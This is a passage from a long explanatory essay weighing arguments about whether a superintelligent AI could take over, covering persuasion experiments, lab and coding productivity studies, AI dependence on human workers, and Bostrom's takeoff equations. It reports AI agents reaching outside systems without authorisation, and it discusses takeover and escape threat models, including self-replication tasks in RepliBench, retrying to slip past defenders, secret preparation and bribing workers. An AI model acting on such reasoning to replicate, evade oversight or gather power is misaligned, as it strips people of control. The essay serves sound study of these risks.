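| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

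The debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics and spent about eight paid hours on research, and the most persuasive won cash prizes. For the coaching, 43 of them practised against the AI that had beaten them and looked up what it would have said at any point in their old conversations. They improved by about one point, which could easily be due to chance. In the first two experiments, none of the 275 human persuaders had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average.

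The AI's lead seems to have come from volume. It replied with an average of 294 words in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers restricted the AI to roughly human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The restriction also cut its checkable factual claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. For humans and AI alike, the number of claims predicted very well how far opinions moved, and false claims seemed to persuade about as well as true ones. Participants were hardly more likely to suspect a partner of lying when more of the partner's claims were false.

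Speed gave the AI an advantage in this experiment, as Bensinger would expect. Davis gave speed little weight because people can wait for a slower machine, but nobody waits an hour for a reply in a live conversation. At human speed, however, the AI was only as good as a well-prepared debater. The results offer some support for speed superintelligence, but none for the idea that a better kind of mind would understand people in ways that humans cannot.

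The effect on behaviour was larger. In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity increased the average donation by 6.6 pence, while the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

Most of these effects wore off. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the AI's effect on their opinions had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had dropped from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. After about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on a new decision about donating. Nobody yet knows whether repeated conversations would make the effects last.

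These participants were paid volunteers with little at stake and no reason to suspect a plot. A machine trying to seize power might have to persuade a few well-placed officials to take serious risks, and those officials might have been warned about it. It might also want to influence millions of people at once, but Hackenburg and colleagues point out that in mass persuasion, reaching people usually matters more than how persuasive each message is. They worry mainly about the power these systems could give people. Companies that build the most persuasive systems could decide which causes those systems argue for, and governments or campaigns that can afford them could gain an advantage over their rivals.

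### AI advice in a laboratory

Bostrom's takeover scenario depends on technology as well as persuasion, and developing technology, unlike persuading people, often takes laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps beginners with such work. In the study, 153 people with almost no laboratory experience had eight weeks to attempt tasks like those involved in producing a virus from its genetic sequence. They were randomly assigned to have access to the leading AI models of mid-2025 or to only the ordinary internet. AI models of that period already did better than experts on some written tests of biological knowledge, so one might have expected a large difference between the groups.

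People with AI and people without it did not differ significantly on the main measure, which required success at three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The AI group did somewhat better at growing cells, with 68.8 per cent succeeding, compared with 55.3 per cent of the others. People with AI also tended to get further through the procedures before they failed.

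With only nine successes, the trial could not have reliably detected a moderate benefit. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8 per cent without AI and 40.4 per cent with it. When they pooled all the tasks after the trial, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely (95 per cent interval 0.74 to 2.62). AI could have slightly reduced the chance of success or raised it considerably, but it probably did not triple it.

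Over the eight weeks, participants who had the AI became less convinced that it was helping, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Both groups rated YouTube as the most useful resource. Watching someone handle cells may teach things that are hard to put into words, much as Amundsen had to learn from the Netsilik in person. The models also often recommended the wrong genetic sequences and materials, and beginners could not spot the errors.

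A superintelligence would presumably not make those mistakes, and the trial predates the models of 2026. It also tested people taking advice, while a machine with its own robots would not depend on people's manual skill. But the trial does show that a system can do better than experts on written tests and still add little to what its users can do in a laboratory. Tests of knowledge are therefore poor evidence of Bostrom's technology superpower.

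### More code but few more releases

Software ought to be where intelligence helps most, since programmers don't need to run experiments on cells or in particle accelerators. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share their work. It compared developers who had adopted AI tools with similar developers a year earlier. The tools ranged from programs that complete a line of code to *agents*, which can carry out a whole task.

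| Measure of output | Output with AI tools, as a multiple of output without them |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (recorded sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Developers with AI tools produced about seventeen times as much code but only 30 per cent more releases. Eastwood, in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, notes that the release figure excludes the most autonomous agents, which cannot release software directly. Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to the stages people still do, such as reviewing changes and preparing a product for launch.

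They estimate the *elasticity of substitution* between AI's output and human effort, which measures how easily one can replace the other. If it were 1, the two would combine much like intelligence and resources in the formula P = I × R, and plenty of one could make up for a shortage of the other. If it were 0, the scarcer input would set the limit, as in P = min(I, R). Their estimate is 0.25, which is closer to the second case.

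A simplified version of their model shows what this means. Let *X* be the code that reaches a stage and *H* the human effort at that stage. If the two matter equally and the elasticity is 0.25, output is

Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

If code (*X*) and human effort (*H*) are both 1, output is 1. Doubling the code while human effort stays the same raises output by 21 per cent, and an infinite amount of code would raise it by only 26 per cent. The real model has several such stages in a row, so the losses build up.

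Even the extra releases may have achieved little. Demirer and colleagues examined four online marketplaces. The number of new applications has grown since 2025 in most of them, but total use of new applications in their first three months has not grown in any of them. Either many of the new products are poor or users have not found them yet. In any case, people have limited time for new software, and much of what matters in a struggle for power is also limited. For example, political parties cannot all win more votes by using AI to write ten times as many leaflets.

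But the elasticity describes how people and AI work together today. Demirer and colleagues expect the bottleneck to ease if AI learns to write code that needs less review or takes over more of the later stages. A superintelligence writing software for its own use would not need a human reviewer or any customers.

### When thinking is only part of the work

The same reasoning applies to any project that combines thinking with slower steps. Suppose that a share *s* of a project's time is thinking and that thinking becomes *k* times faster. The thinking now takes *s/k* of the original time, and everything else still takes 1 − *s*. The whole project speeds up by a factor of

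1/((1 − s) + s/k)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law and use it to calculate how much faster a program runs when only part of it is sped up. However large *k* becomes, the result cannot exceed 1/(1 − *s*).

| Share of time spent thinking | Thinking 10 times faster | 1,000 times faster | 1,000,000 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |

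A ten-year research programme might consist of five years of thought and five years of experiments. With Bensinger's millionfold speed-up, the thinking would take less than three minutes, but the experiments would still take five years, so the programme would go only twice as fast.

In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, applied an idea from economics to this problem. An air force with too few planes gains little by hiring more pilots, and a world with plenty of intelligence may likewise be short of something else. He therefore proposed asking about the "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much a little more intelligence would add in a given situation. The limits he listed included the speed of the physical world, missing data, systems too chaotic to predict, laws and customs, and the laws of physics.

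Amodei still guessed that AI could speed up biology about tenfold, so that 50 to 100 years of progress might take 5 to 10. By the formula, faster thinking alone can produce a tenfold gain only if thinking now takes up at least 90 per cent of the time. That seems far too high for a science full of slow experiments and clinical trials, so his forecast requires AI to shorten those steps as well.

He thought it would, and this is the main reply to the bottleneck argument. The formula treats the slow steps as fixed, but a superior mind might find a route that needs fewer of them. It could choose more informative experiments, run many at once, or learn from old data that nobody had analysed properly. If it makes the slow part *m* times shorter, the speed-up becomes

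1/((1 − s)/m + s/k)

In the ten-year programme, cutting the experiments from five years to six months (*m* = 10) would raise the speed-up from 2 to 20. Better judgement about what to test would then help far more than another millionfold increase in speed. This favours quality superintelligence, the form for which Bostrom has the least evidence.

AlphaFold, an AI system from Google DeepMind, is a good example of such a shortcut in biology. It predicts the shapes of proteins in minutes or hours, where laboratory work can take months or years. But it learned to do so from well over 100,000 shapes that scientists had already worked out the slow way, so it removed the need for many future experiments only by relying on past ones. How often such shortcuts exist depends on the field, and we can't infer it from the formula or from one success.

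Even a twofold speed-up could give a project a worrying lead over rivals that face the same slow steps. If the project finished a weapon in five years and everyone else took ten, it would be the only one with that weapon for five years, longer than the American nuclear monopoly lasted.

### Capability and power

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that the discussion should be about power, the ability to change one's environment, rather than intelligence. Like Henrich, they attribute the growth of human power to knowledge and tools, not to changes in biology. They accept that AI may go on becoming more capable indefinitely, but deny that it must therefore become more powerful, since people can decide what a capable system may access and do, and can monitor it and shut it down.

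They also doubted that capability would grow without limit in every field. They predicted that AI would not do much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. The donation experiment is slight evidence against this prediction, since the AI got people to give up more money than professionals did. But the money was part of a £1 bonus and went to a children's charity, so this is not really the kind of case they had in mind.

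Most of the evidence from human affairs fits the separation between capability and power. Swedish managers who scored higher than their chief executives did not get the job, and writing seventeen times as much code did not produce seventeen times as much software. In both cases, the results depended on other people as well as on ability. Cortés is an exception, because nobody in Mexico had decided to give him power over the country, yet he got it from groups who each thought they were using him.

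Some of the human steps that slow AI down also keep it under control. A programmer who reviews an agent's code delays the release, but may also catch something dangerous. Companies have a strong reason to remove such delays, and Eastwood recommends that managers look for ways AI can ease them, including by cutting the red tape around approvals. Each time a company drops an approval to get more out of its AI, the system's capability gives it a little more power.

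## Could an AI do without human labour and cooperation?

A company that let its AI act without human approval would still need people to keep the AI running. Workers mine the materials for its chips, build the data centres, generate the electricity and replace the parts that fail. Living things do the equivalent work themselves by feeding, healing and reproducing. Some critics think this difference protects people from any machine, however intelligent, because a machine that got rid of them would soon stop working.

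### Competence at survival

Blair Fix made this argument in 2023 on his blog, Economics from the Top Down. In his view, evolution selects only for competence, the ability to survive and reproduce, whether or not that involves intelligence. He uses the philosopher Daniel Dennett's phrase "competence without comprehension" to describe how most living things do this. A virus takes over its host's cells without understanding the genetic code, and people digest food without knowing how their cells do it.

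Fix then argues that an AI depends on people to design its "metabolism" and supply its energy. If they stopped powering and repairing the computers that run ChatGPT, he says, its intelligence would last "a few seconds at best". He doubts that engineers could design a machine that sustains itself, because living things became competent through an immense amount of trial and error. He suspects that the best way to make one would be to build an artificial cell and let it evolve for a billion years. He puts the existential risk from AI at "precisely zero" until a machine has a body that can maintain and copy itself, because until then people can always unplug it.

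Fix's own example of the virus counts against that figure. Viruses cannot reproduce without a host, yet they have killed enormous numbers of people. Dependence limits how long a machine could outlast humanity, but not how much damage it could do first. As with Davis's off switch, people would also have to know when to cut the machine off.

### Mutual dependence

Richards and colleagues, who think extinction by a rogue AI is very unlikely but not impossible, make a more careful version of the argument. They say a superintelligence would presumably try to preserve people, because it would see that it needs them as much as they need the plants that produce their oxygen. It could regard people as superfluous only if mining, shipping, power plants, chip factories, data centre construction and internet cable laying were all fully automated. They expect this to take a long time, because robotics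 can't improve as quickly as AI, which benefits from almost instant digital copying. Every major step towards full automation would also be a "natural checkpoint" at which people could intervene.

But one side can depend on the other and still control it, as beekeepers do with their bees and slaveholders did with the people they enslaved. An AI that needed human workers would have a reason to keep enough of them alive and working, but no reason to let them govern themselves.

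The argument also assumes that the AI understands its dependence on people and wants to survive. Richards and colleagues accept that a flawed AI with control over nuclear weapons could kill millions of people, and such a system might not consider that it needs the people it kills.

An AI's dependence on people is a much better defence against extinction. Michael Vermeer of RAND, an American research organisation, examined whether AI could kill everyone and wrote about it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans*. According to The Sociable, RAND's report gives four requirements: the AI would need to have extinction as its objective, connect with key physical systems, persuade or deceive people, and operate without human maintainers. ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist* quotes Vermeer's conclusion that a plan lacking any of the four would fail. The last requirement applies even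 to an AI that doesn't care about its own future. After releasing a pandemic, for example, it would have to keep running long enough to hunt down isolated survivors, after the people who ran the power stations were dead or gone.

Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* replies that people who had lost control would probably never regain it, so an AI could wait until it no longer needed them. This is a good reply if an AI could take control while it still depended on human workers. If it couldn't, much depends on how soon machines could replace those workers.

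### What an AI population would need

In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra of METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, proposed calling an AI population self-sufficient if it could keep copying itself indefinitely after every human suddenly died. Its robots would first have to maintain the power supply, chips and buildings. The population might grow for a while by making its code more efficient, so that more copies fitted on the same chips. After that it would have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and build new data centres and power plants. It would also have to find substitutes for materials that ran out and survive dangers such as geomagnetic storms.

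Cotra says AI systems clearly cannot do all this today. Later in 2026, she and Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, discussed how soon AI systems might be able to. The table draws mainly on their discussion, *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans*.

| Need | Work involved | State of automation in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | Building and maintaining power plants and the grid | Still needs people, though nobody in the discussion knew how many |
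| Chips | Mining, making wafers, running chip factories | Machines probably do most routine factory work, while people fix the machines and know the right settings |
| Repair | Replacing worn parts in machines, buildings and cables | Many scattered jobs that only people can do |
| Robots | Handling objects anywhere people now do | About 10,000 humanoid robots a year, which are not yet very useful |
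| Access | Accounts, money, and permission to use sites and equipment | AI models can do many simplified versions of the online tasks |

Most of these entries are informed judgements, not measurements. Cotra would like someone to map the whole supply chain and count the people in it, including those at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the leading AI chips. She guessed that tens of millions of people sustain today's AI systems, and Lee agreed.

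Cotra and Lee disagree mainly about robots. Cotra thinks humanoid robots are not very useful because they have bad brains, which AI companies are improving quickly. If she is right, progress in AI would speed up robotics, and Richards and colleagues would be wrong to expect robotics to lag far behind. Lee thinks the bodies are a serious problem too. A human hand has many touch sensors and can apply exactly the right force, and a human body can work for decades.

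Simple arithmetic shows why durability matters. If factories make 10,000 robots in the first year and double their output every year, the total after *n* years is

10,000 × (2ⁿ − 1)

This comes to about 10 million after ten years and passes 100 million in the fourteenth. But the number of working robots also depends on how long each one lasts. Factories that made 10 million a year could sustain 100 million robots if each lasted ten years, but only about 190,000 if each lasted a week. Lee gives the example of a robot that must return to the factory every week because a motor in its elbow wears out. AI systems could manage with such robots if they needed only a few, but Lee thinks they would need millions, in places as scattered as Chilean mines and the crawl spaces under houses.

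Know-how is another obstacle. Lee imagines everyone in the semiconductor industry disappearing, with the machines and textbooks left behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the factories, because thousands of workers know things about particular machines that nobody has written down. Cotra replies that companies would have a reason to let AI into the factories to learn this knowledge, because they would profit from training it. She adds that a sufficiently intelligent AI could work out the rest by reading and experimenting.

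Cotra thinks a self-sufficient AI population is more likely than not within ten years and possible within five. Lee gives it less than a 10 per cent chance within 20 years. His median forecast is 50 years, and he sees a 10 to 20 per cent chance that it never happens. He bases this largely on how slowly earlier robots spread. Six years ago he saw small delivery robots working well on a university campus and expected them to be everywhere soon, but they still aren't. Lee is right that self-driving cars have also spread slowly, but engineers got them working sooner than Fix's argument suggested. In 2023 Fix cited driving as an ordinary human skill that engineers struggled to reproduce. Lee now says that Waymo basically has working self-driving cars, though it will need years to put them into most taxis.

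Cotra also mentions the stranger possibility that very intelligent AI systems might direct laboratory research that produced tiny, partly biological machines able to copy themselves. This resembles Fix's artificial cell, with deliberate design in place of a billion years of evolution. Lee accepts that sufficiently intelligent AI would probably find something like this eventually, but thinks it could take decades. Nobody has made such a machine, so this route depends on the kind of scientific power that Bostrom's critics doubt intelligence would bring.

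The long list of obstacles supports Richards and colleagues' claim that people will have many chances to intervene. People are less likely to recognise the last of those chances. Lee expects companies to automate 95 to 99 per cent of a job and hire a person for the rest, and each step will look like ordinary cost-cutting. Cotra expects a period in which a few people still do odd jobs throughout the supply chain and nobody knows whether the machines could manage without them. She also expects AI companies and chip makers to race towards full automation as soon as it becomes possible, because it would make their products faster and cheaper to make.

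### Copying itself onto other computers

A program can copy itself without building anything if it can find computers to run on. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, tests some of the necessary skills with a set of 20 tasks called RepliBench. The tasks involve obtaining a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and computing power, copying the model onto the new computers and staying there. In one task, the model must pass the identity checks that financial services require, and in another it must buy computing power from a cloud provider.

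UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, gives results for 11 of the tasks. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time, but by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60 per cent of the time.

UK AISI nevertheless judged these models unlikely to replicate themselves in real-world conditions. The tasks are simplified, and many simulate outside services such as payment processors. The models did best at obtaining money and computing power and worst at copying themselves and keeping their access. In its earlier account of RepliBench, UK AISI explains that a model that fails some tasks probably can't replicate on its own, but one that passes them all might still fail outside the laboratory.

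A real attempt would also require a model to complete several steps in a row without anyone noticing. Suppose that there are four steps and that each has an independent 60 per cent chance of success. The chance of completing all four is then 0.6⁴, or about 13 per cent. That is low for a single attempt, but a program can try again. Over ten independent attempts, the chance of at least one success would be

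1 − (1 − 0.6⁴)¹⁰

or about 75 per cent. Defenders could prevent this if they noticed the first failure and blocked the rest. So the real risk depends on how well people watch for such attempts as well as on how skilled the models are.

When it published these results, UK AISI had no evidence that any model had tried to replicate itself unprompted. It had tested models released up to October 2025, and newer ones may be more capable. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had reached outside systems without authorisation.

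Even a model that copied itself would run on computers that people power and repair. RepliBench therefore tests only the last need in the table, access, and does not cover mines or power plants. But access alone would weaken Fix's assurance that people can pull the plug. They would first have to find every copy, because switching off every computer that might contain one would greatly harm everyone who relied on them.

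### Getting people to do the work

An AI that needs human labour might buy it. In February 2026 a start-up launched RentAHuman, a website where AI agents hire people for physical tasks. Later that month Semafor's *AI agents turn to humans for manual labor tasks* reported more than 11,000 job advertisements on the site, including one for counting pigeons in Washington at $30 an hour. An agent helping to run a convention noticed that the beer was running low and paid someone to deliver more.

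The site is weak evidence of real demand. The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans* described it as probably a joke, and the reporter in Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026) earned nothing. The company says on its page at Y Combinator, a start-up investor, that it now has serious uses, such as a laundromat managed by an AI. Even if the business fails, the beer example shows that an agent with money can get physical work done without a body and without deceiving anyone.

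How an AI would get the money is harder to explain. Grace points out that a company that sells an AI's work normally keeps the proceeds, so the AI would have to steal money, earn it secretly or persuade its owners to let it spend some. Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined* argues that AIs with roughly human abilities could come to outnumber people and have more resources than people do. If so, AIs could pay for a lot of labour without being superintelligent, but they would first have to get control of those resources.

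An AI might also persuade people to help it, though when AI systems out-argued expert debaters, the changes in opinion were mostly short-lived. Richards and colleagues recommend teaching people to recognise manipulation by AI and building software to block it, as companies already do against fraudulent emails. Such training might help an official who received a strange request, but it would do little for a courier asked to make an ordinary delivery, who would see no sign of manipulation.

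Most of the people an AI relied on would not need persuading. A technician at a power station helps supply electricity to every computer on the grid, whoever is using it. Hardly any of the tens of millions of people in Cotra's guess would have to know what they were helping, as long as the AI stayed hidden. Dependence on human workers therefore protects better against an open seizure of power, which would give them a reason to stop working, than against secret preparation.

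Once the conflict was in the open, it would matter a great deal how many human workers the AI systems needed. Cotra says that if they needed only thousands or hundreds, a small group of coerced workers or willing defectors could be enough. Bribing a thousand people with $1 million each would cost $1 billion, while bribing ten million would cost $10 trillion and be far harder to keep secret. Automation could therefore make people much less safe long before it replaced every worker.

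Cotra thinks AI systems could plausibly take over the world and keep control of it while people still did essential physical work. Lee describes how this might look, with an AI making all the major decisions and people wearing cameras and earpieces so that it can tell them exactly what to do. He thinks this could be possible a decade or more before robots can replace human workers, but he hopes people would refuse to live that way. Refusal would work only if enough people stopped work together and could survive the stoppage. That would be difficult if the same AI ran the hospitals and the food supply, because people would then depend on it at least as much as it depended on them.

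### Losing influence as people become less necessary

People might also lose control without any AI trying to take it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies, governments and cultures serve human interests partly because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because they need human labour and thought. That need means they have to keep people reasonably healthy, educated and willing to cooperate. Kulveit and colleagues think this second reason is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society that didn't depend on human labour and thought.

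They agree with Richards and colleagues that dependence protects people. But like Hendrycks, they expect competition to push companies and governments into handing more work to AI, which would gradually remove this protection. Their argument doesn't require the selfish systems that Hendrycks predicts, since this could happen even if AI systems always did exactly what their users asked.

Governments are the clearest case. They need taxpayers, and they need police officers and soldiers, who can refuse an order to fire on a crowd. Some states that live on oil revenue need much less tax from their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them. Kulveit and colleagues fear that a state funded by AI profits and policed by machines would have even less reason to listen to its citizens. Wages currently make up about 60 per cent of American GDP. Replacing lost wages with payments from the state could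 make the problem worse, because people who lived on those payments could not threaten to withhold work or taxes, as wage earners can.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people stay comfortable, perhaps even richer than before, but lose their influence over what happens. In absolute disempowerment, they can no longer secure basic needs because machines outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. Relative disempowerment could happen while people still did some necessary work. In a simple model that the paper uses as an illustration, wages rise at first as machines take over more tasks, then collapse before machines can do everything. If that is right, people could lose their bargaining power while some of their work was still needed, and they would have little warning because their wages would have been rising.

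*Why do we need social singularity* (2026) objects that such scenarios assume uninterrupted technological progress. Lee's doubts about robots give one reason to expect interruptions. If machines remained poor at physical work for 50 years, people would keep some leverage for that long. But a company doesn't need robots to let an AI decide whom it hires, where it invests and which suppliers it uses. Human thought could lose its value well before physical labour did, leaving people to carry out decisions made by machines, as in Lee's example of the earpieces.

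Fix raises a different objection in a 2023 post, arguing that automation cannot cause lasting mass unemployment. Workers are also customers, so if companies replaced them without creating new jobs, revenue would collapse and investment in machines would stop. A reader of the blog compared this to a tragedy of the commons. Each company gains by cutting its own wage bill, even if all of them lose when everyone does it, so the collapse might come too late to protect anyone's job. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that companies will always need human customers. They imagine an economy in which AI systems control most of the resources and spend them mainly on more computing infrastructure. Such an economy could keep growing while its human customers became poorer.

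## Could one AI system get far enough ahead of the rest?

In an economy like the one Kulveit and colleagues describe, many AI systems hold power together, whereas Bostrom's takeover scenario has a single machine with no equals. That machine would face rival AI systems and people using AI to defend themselves. Even if intelligence brings power, the machine would need a large lead over all of them.

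Bostrom thinks one AI system could get far enough ahead of the rest because an AI that improves itself may progress extremely fast. A rival that started a few months later could then be far behind in ability.

### The takeoff equation

In chapter 4 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom writes the speed of a takeoff as

dI/dt = O/R

The left-hand side is the rate at which a system's intelligence, *I*, changes. *O* is *optimisation power*, the effort that people and the system itself put into improving it. *R* is *recalcitrance*, or how strongly the system resists that effort.

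Bostrom expects effort to grow during a takeoff, because a promising project will attract money and researchers and the AI will do more and more of the work itself. The *crossover* is his term for the point at which the AI starts to contribute more than everyone else. He also thinks recalcitrance, the difficulty of improving the system, may be low around the human level. A project could run twice as many copies of its AI by spending twice as much on computers, and an AI that learned to read as well as a person could absorb the whole internet.

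A commenter on *Superintelligence 6*, another post from the reading group on the book, found this case weak. Spare computers and unread text can each give only one boost, and the commenter thought AI projects had probably used up both. Developers have since trained AI systems on an enormous share of human writing, so the objection looks right about the text. If so, the case for a fast takeoff depends mostly on a huge increase in effort.

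Bostrom solves the equation for two cases. In the simpler one, the AI supplies all the effort, so that O = I, and recalcitrance is a constant, *k*. Then dI/dt = I/k, and the solution is

I = A·e^(t/k)

where *A* is the AI's intelligence at the start. This is exponential growth. If *k* is one year, intelligence doubles about every eight months and takes about seven years to grow a thousandfold.

Growth is much more dramatic if recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises. Suppose that R = 1/I and that the AI again supplies all the effort. Then dI/dt = I², and the solution is

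I = A/(1 − A·t)

The bottom of the fraction reaches zero when t = 1/A, so intelligence becomes infinite after a finite time.

Bostrom's own version of this second case includes a constant amount of outside effort, *c*. He supposes that before the crossover this effort doubles the system's intelligence every 18 months, roughly the historical rate for hardware and software together. Constant effort can produce regular doublings only if recalcitrance keeps falling, as 1/I. He then assumes that it goes on falling in the same way after the crossover, when the AI devotes all its intelligence to improving itself. The equation becomes dI/dt = (c + I)·I. With *t* in months since the crossover, when I = c, the solution is

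I = c·2^(t/18)/(2 − 2^(t/18))

The AI's intelligence doubles after 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold after about 17.9 months, and becomes infinite at 18 months. The 18 months comes from Bostrom's assumption that intelligence doubled every 18 months before the crossover. If he had assumed five years instead, the equation would have made intelligence infinite at five years.

The result also depends heavily on what happens to recalcitrance after the crossover. The first row of the table shows Bostrom's case, and the other rows change only the assumption about recalcitrance.

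| Recalcitrance after the crossover | Time to double | Time to grow a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps falling as intelligence rises | 7.5 months | 18 months |
| Stays constant | 10.5 months | 13 years |
| Rises in proportion to intelligence | 15 months | 2,100 years |

The first doubling takes 7 to 16 months in every case, so someone watching the start of a takeoff would find it hard to tell which row described it.

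Bostrom uses the equations only to illustrate that a takeoff tends to go faster once an AI contributes to its own improvement than it otherwise would. That is true in all three rows, but it is much weaker than the claim that the takeoff will be fast. He does not treat 18 months as a forecast, and he says that physical limits, if nothing else, would stop the growth before it became infinite. He thinks a fast or medium takeoff is more likely than a slow one, though he doesn't rule that out.

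### How a few months could become decisive

To estimate how far apart rival AI projects might be, Bostrom looks at six technologies that the United States and the Soviet Union raced to develop, including the atomic bomb and human spaceflight. The slower country was between one month and five years behind. With a gap like that, if a takeoff lasts days or weeks, the first project will almost certainly finish its takeoff before the second begins. If it lasts decades, several projects will probably go through it at the same time.

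A takeoff of intermediate length could still produce a decisive lead. Bostrom imagines that an AI takes nine months to get from human level to the crossover and only three more to become strongly superintelligent. A rival project six months behind would then still be three months short of the crossover. He compares the two projects to cyclists on a steep hill, where the gap widens when the first reaches the top and starts down the other side.

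Rivals can also catch up by copying. Bostrom accepts this, but thinks a follower who falls too far behind may no longer understand the leader's discoveries well enough to use them. The leader might also keep its work secret or sabotage its competitors. Secrecy may be easier for an AI than for a human organisation, whose employees can leave or take bribes, because the parts of an AI need not have interests of their own. China kept the secret of silk production for over two thousand years, but Bostrom notes that technology has spread much faster in recent centuries.

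### Hanson on many small innovations

The economist Robin Hanson objected in 2014 that Bostrom had not explained how a single project could pull so far ahead. Hanson had spent nine years as an AI researcher and had debated the same question with Yudkowsky in 2008. He accepted that machines would eventually be better than people at almost every mental task, but doubted that one project with a tiny fraction of the world's resources could go within weeks from weaker than a single person to able to take over the world.

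In Hanson's view, a mind is a large collection of specialised parts, and "intelligence" is a name for doing well on average at many tasks. An AI good at a wide range of tasks would probably need thousands of good parts, so nobody could make it vastly more intelligent by improving one of them. People usually sell access to their improvements, and others build on them. A project that kept its discoveries to itself would lose the income it needed to grow. And if better software helps people write better software, it should help the project's competitors too. To take over the world, the project would have to innovate faster than everybody else combined, and Hanson saw no reason to expect that.

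He compared Bostrom's scenario to someone in the year 1000 who had heard that a powerful thing called industry was coming and would involve iron and coal. That person might picture a blacksmith forging an industry and threatening the town with it. Real industry needed thousands of inventions and spread across thousands of places.

A reader replied that small changes in thinking can have enormous effects without any new technology. Ignaz Semmelweis cut deaths in a maternity ward by making doctors wash their hands, and Malcolm McLean transformed trade by putting cargo in standard containers. These improvements were simple, but they don't help Bostrom's argument much, because neither man gained power over the rest of the world. Many doctors resisted Semmelweis for years, and anyone could copy McLean's container.

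MIRI's reply to Davis contains a better answer to Hanson's point about separate parts. It quotes the philosopher David Chalmers, whose version of the argument replaces intelligence with programming ability. If people can build a system that programs better than they do, that system should be able to build a still better programmer, and so on. If programming ability correlates with other kinds of reasoning ability, those will improve as well. An AI could then use its programming skill to improve thousands of separate parts, even if there is no single quantity called intelligence. MIRI leaves open whether the improvements would speed up or repeatedly stall, and whether abilities such as strategy would improve as fast as programming.

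Hanson seems to have been wrong that AI would improve mainly part by part, since larger models with more training data have improved at many tasks at once. But competitors have been able to use the same methods, as he would expect. Chalmers's argument doesn't explain why only one project would have a self-improving programmer. Bostrom's best answer is secrecy combined with a head start. This would work only if the leader gained more from its own AI than it could have gained from trading ideas with the rest of the world.

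Hanson did allow for one kind of sudden jump, in whole brain emulation. An emulation that almost works is of little use, so the first one that fully works might be a very large advance.

### Benthall on the limits of self-modification

Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, questions the other half of Bostrom's equation, arguing that recalcitrance might rise with intelligence because an AI would make the easy improvements first and then have to search longer for each new one. If effort and recalcitrance both rise in proportion to intelligence, intelligence grows at a constant rate and there is no explosion. The third row of the table shows an example.

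To find out whether recalcitrance would rise, Benthall examines one task, prediction, which an AI would need for nearly everything else. He models a predicting agent with Bayes' rule,

P(H|D) = P(D|H)·P(H)/P(D)

Here *H* is a hypothesis and *D* is the data. The agent starts with a prior probability for the hypothesis, P(H), and uses the data to update it. Benthall finds four ways in which it could make better predictions:

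- *Accuracy.* It can do the calculation more exactly, but nothing is better than a perfect calculation.
- *Speed.* It can calculate faster, up to the limit of its hardware.
- *Prior.* It would do better with a better starting point, but it has no intelligent way to choose one without data.
- *Data.* It can learn more about the world, but to do so it has to interact with the world.

The coin tosses in Laplace's rule illustrate these limits. Once an agent has worked out what the tosses so far imply, it can learn more about the coin only by seeing another toss, not by changing its own program. Benthall concludes that an AI that could only rewrite itself would soon stop improving, and that people worried about AI should pay more attention to who controls data and hardware.

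These limits on prediction do not show how close present systems are to reaching them. Exact Bayesian calculation is far too slow for most real problems, so an AI could keep improving its approximations for a long time. It may also have data it has not fully used. For example, a program's code contains everything an attacker needs to find many of its security flaws, but finding them still takes analysis. In a game with exact rules, such as Go, an AI can even produce its own data, as AlphaGo Zero did.

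Bostrom also expects the AI to acquire more computers, not just rewrite its own code, and it could collect data over the internet or through people. Benthall knows this, but argues that both would become harder to get as the AI used up the easy sources. That seems likely for data from biology experiments and less likely for computers, which a rich company can buy by the hundred thousand. Benthall says his case against an intelligence explosion is not decisive, but it gives a reason to expect that a runaway AI would be visible, because it would have to get its data and hardware from somewhere.

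### How large the leads are in 2026

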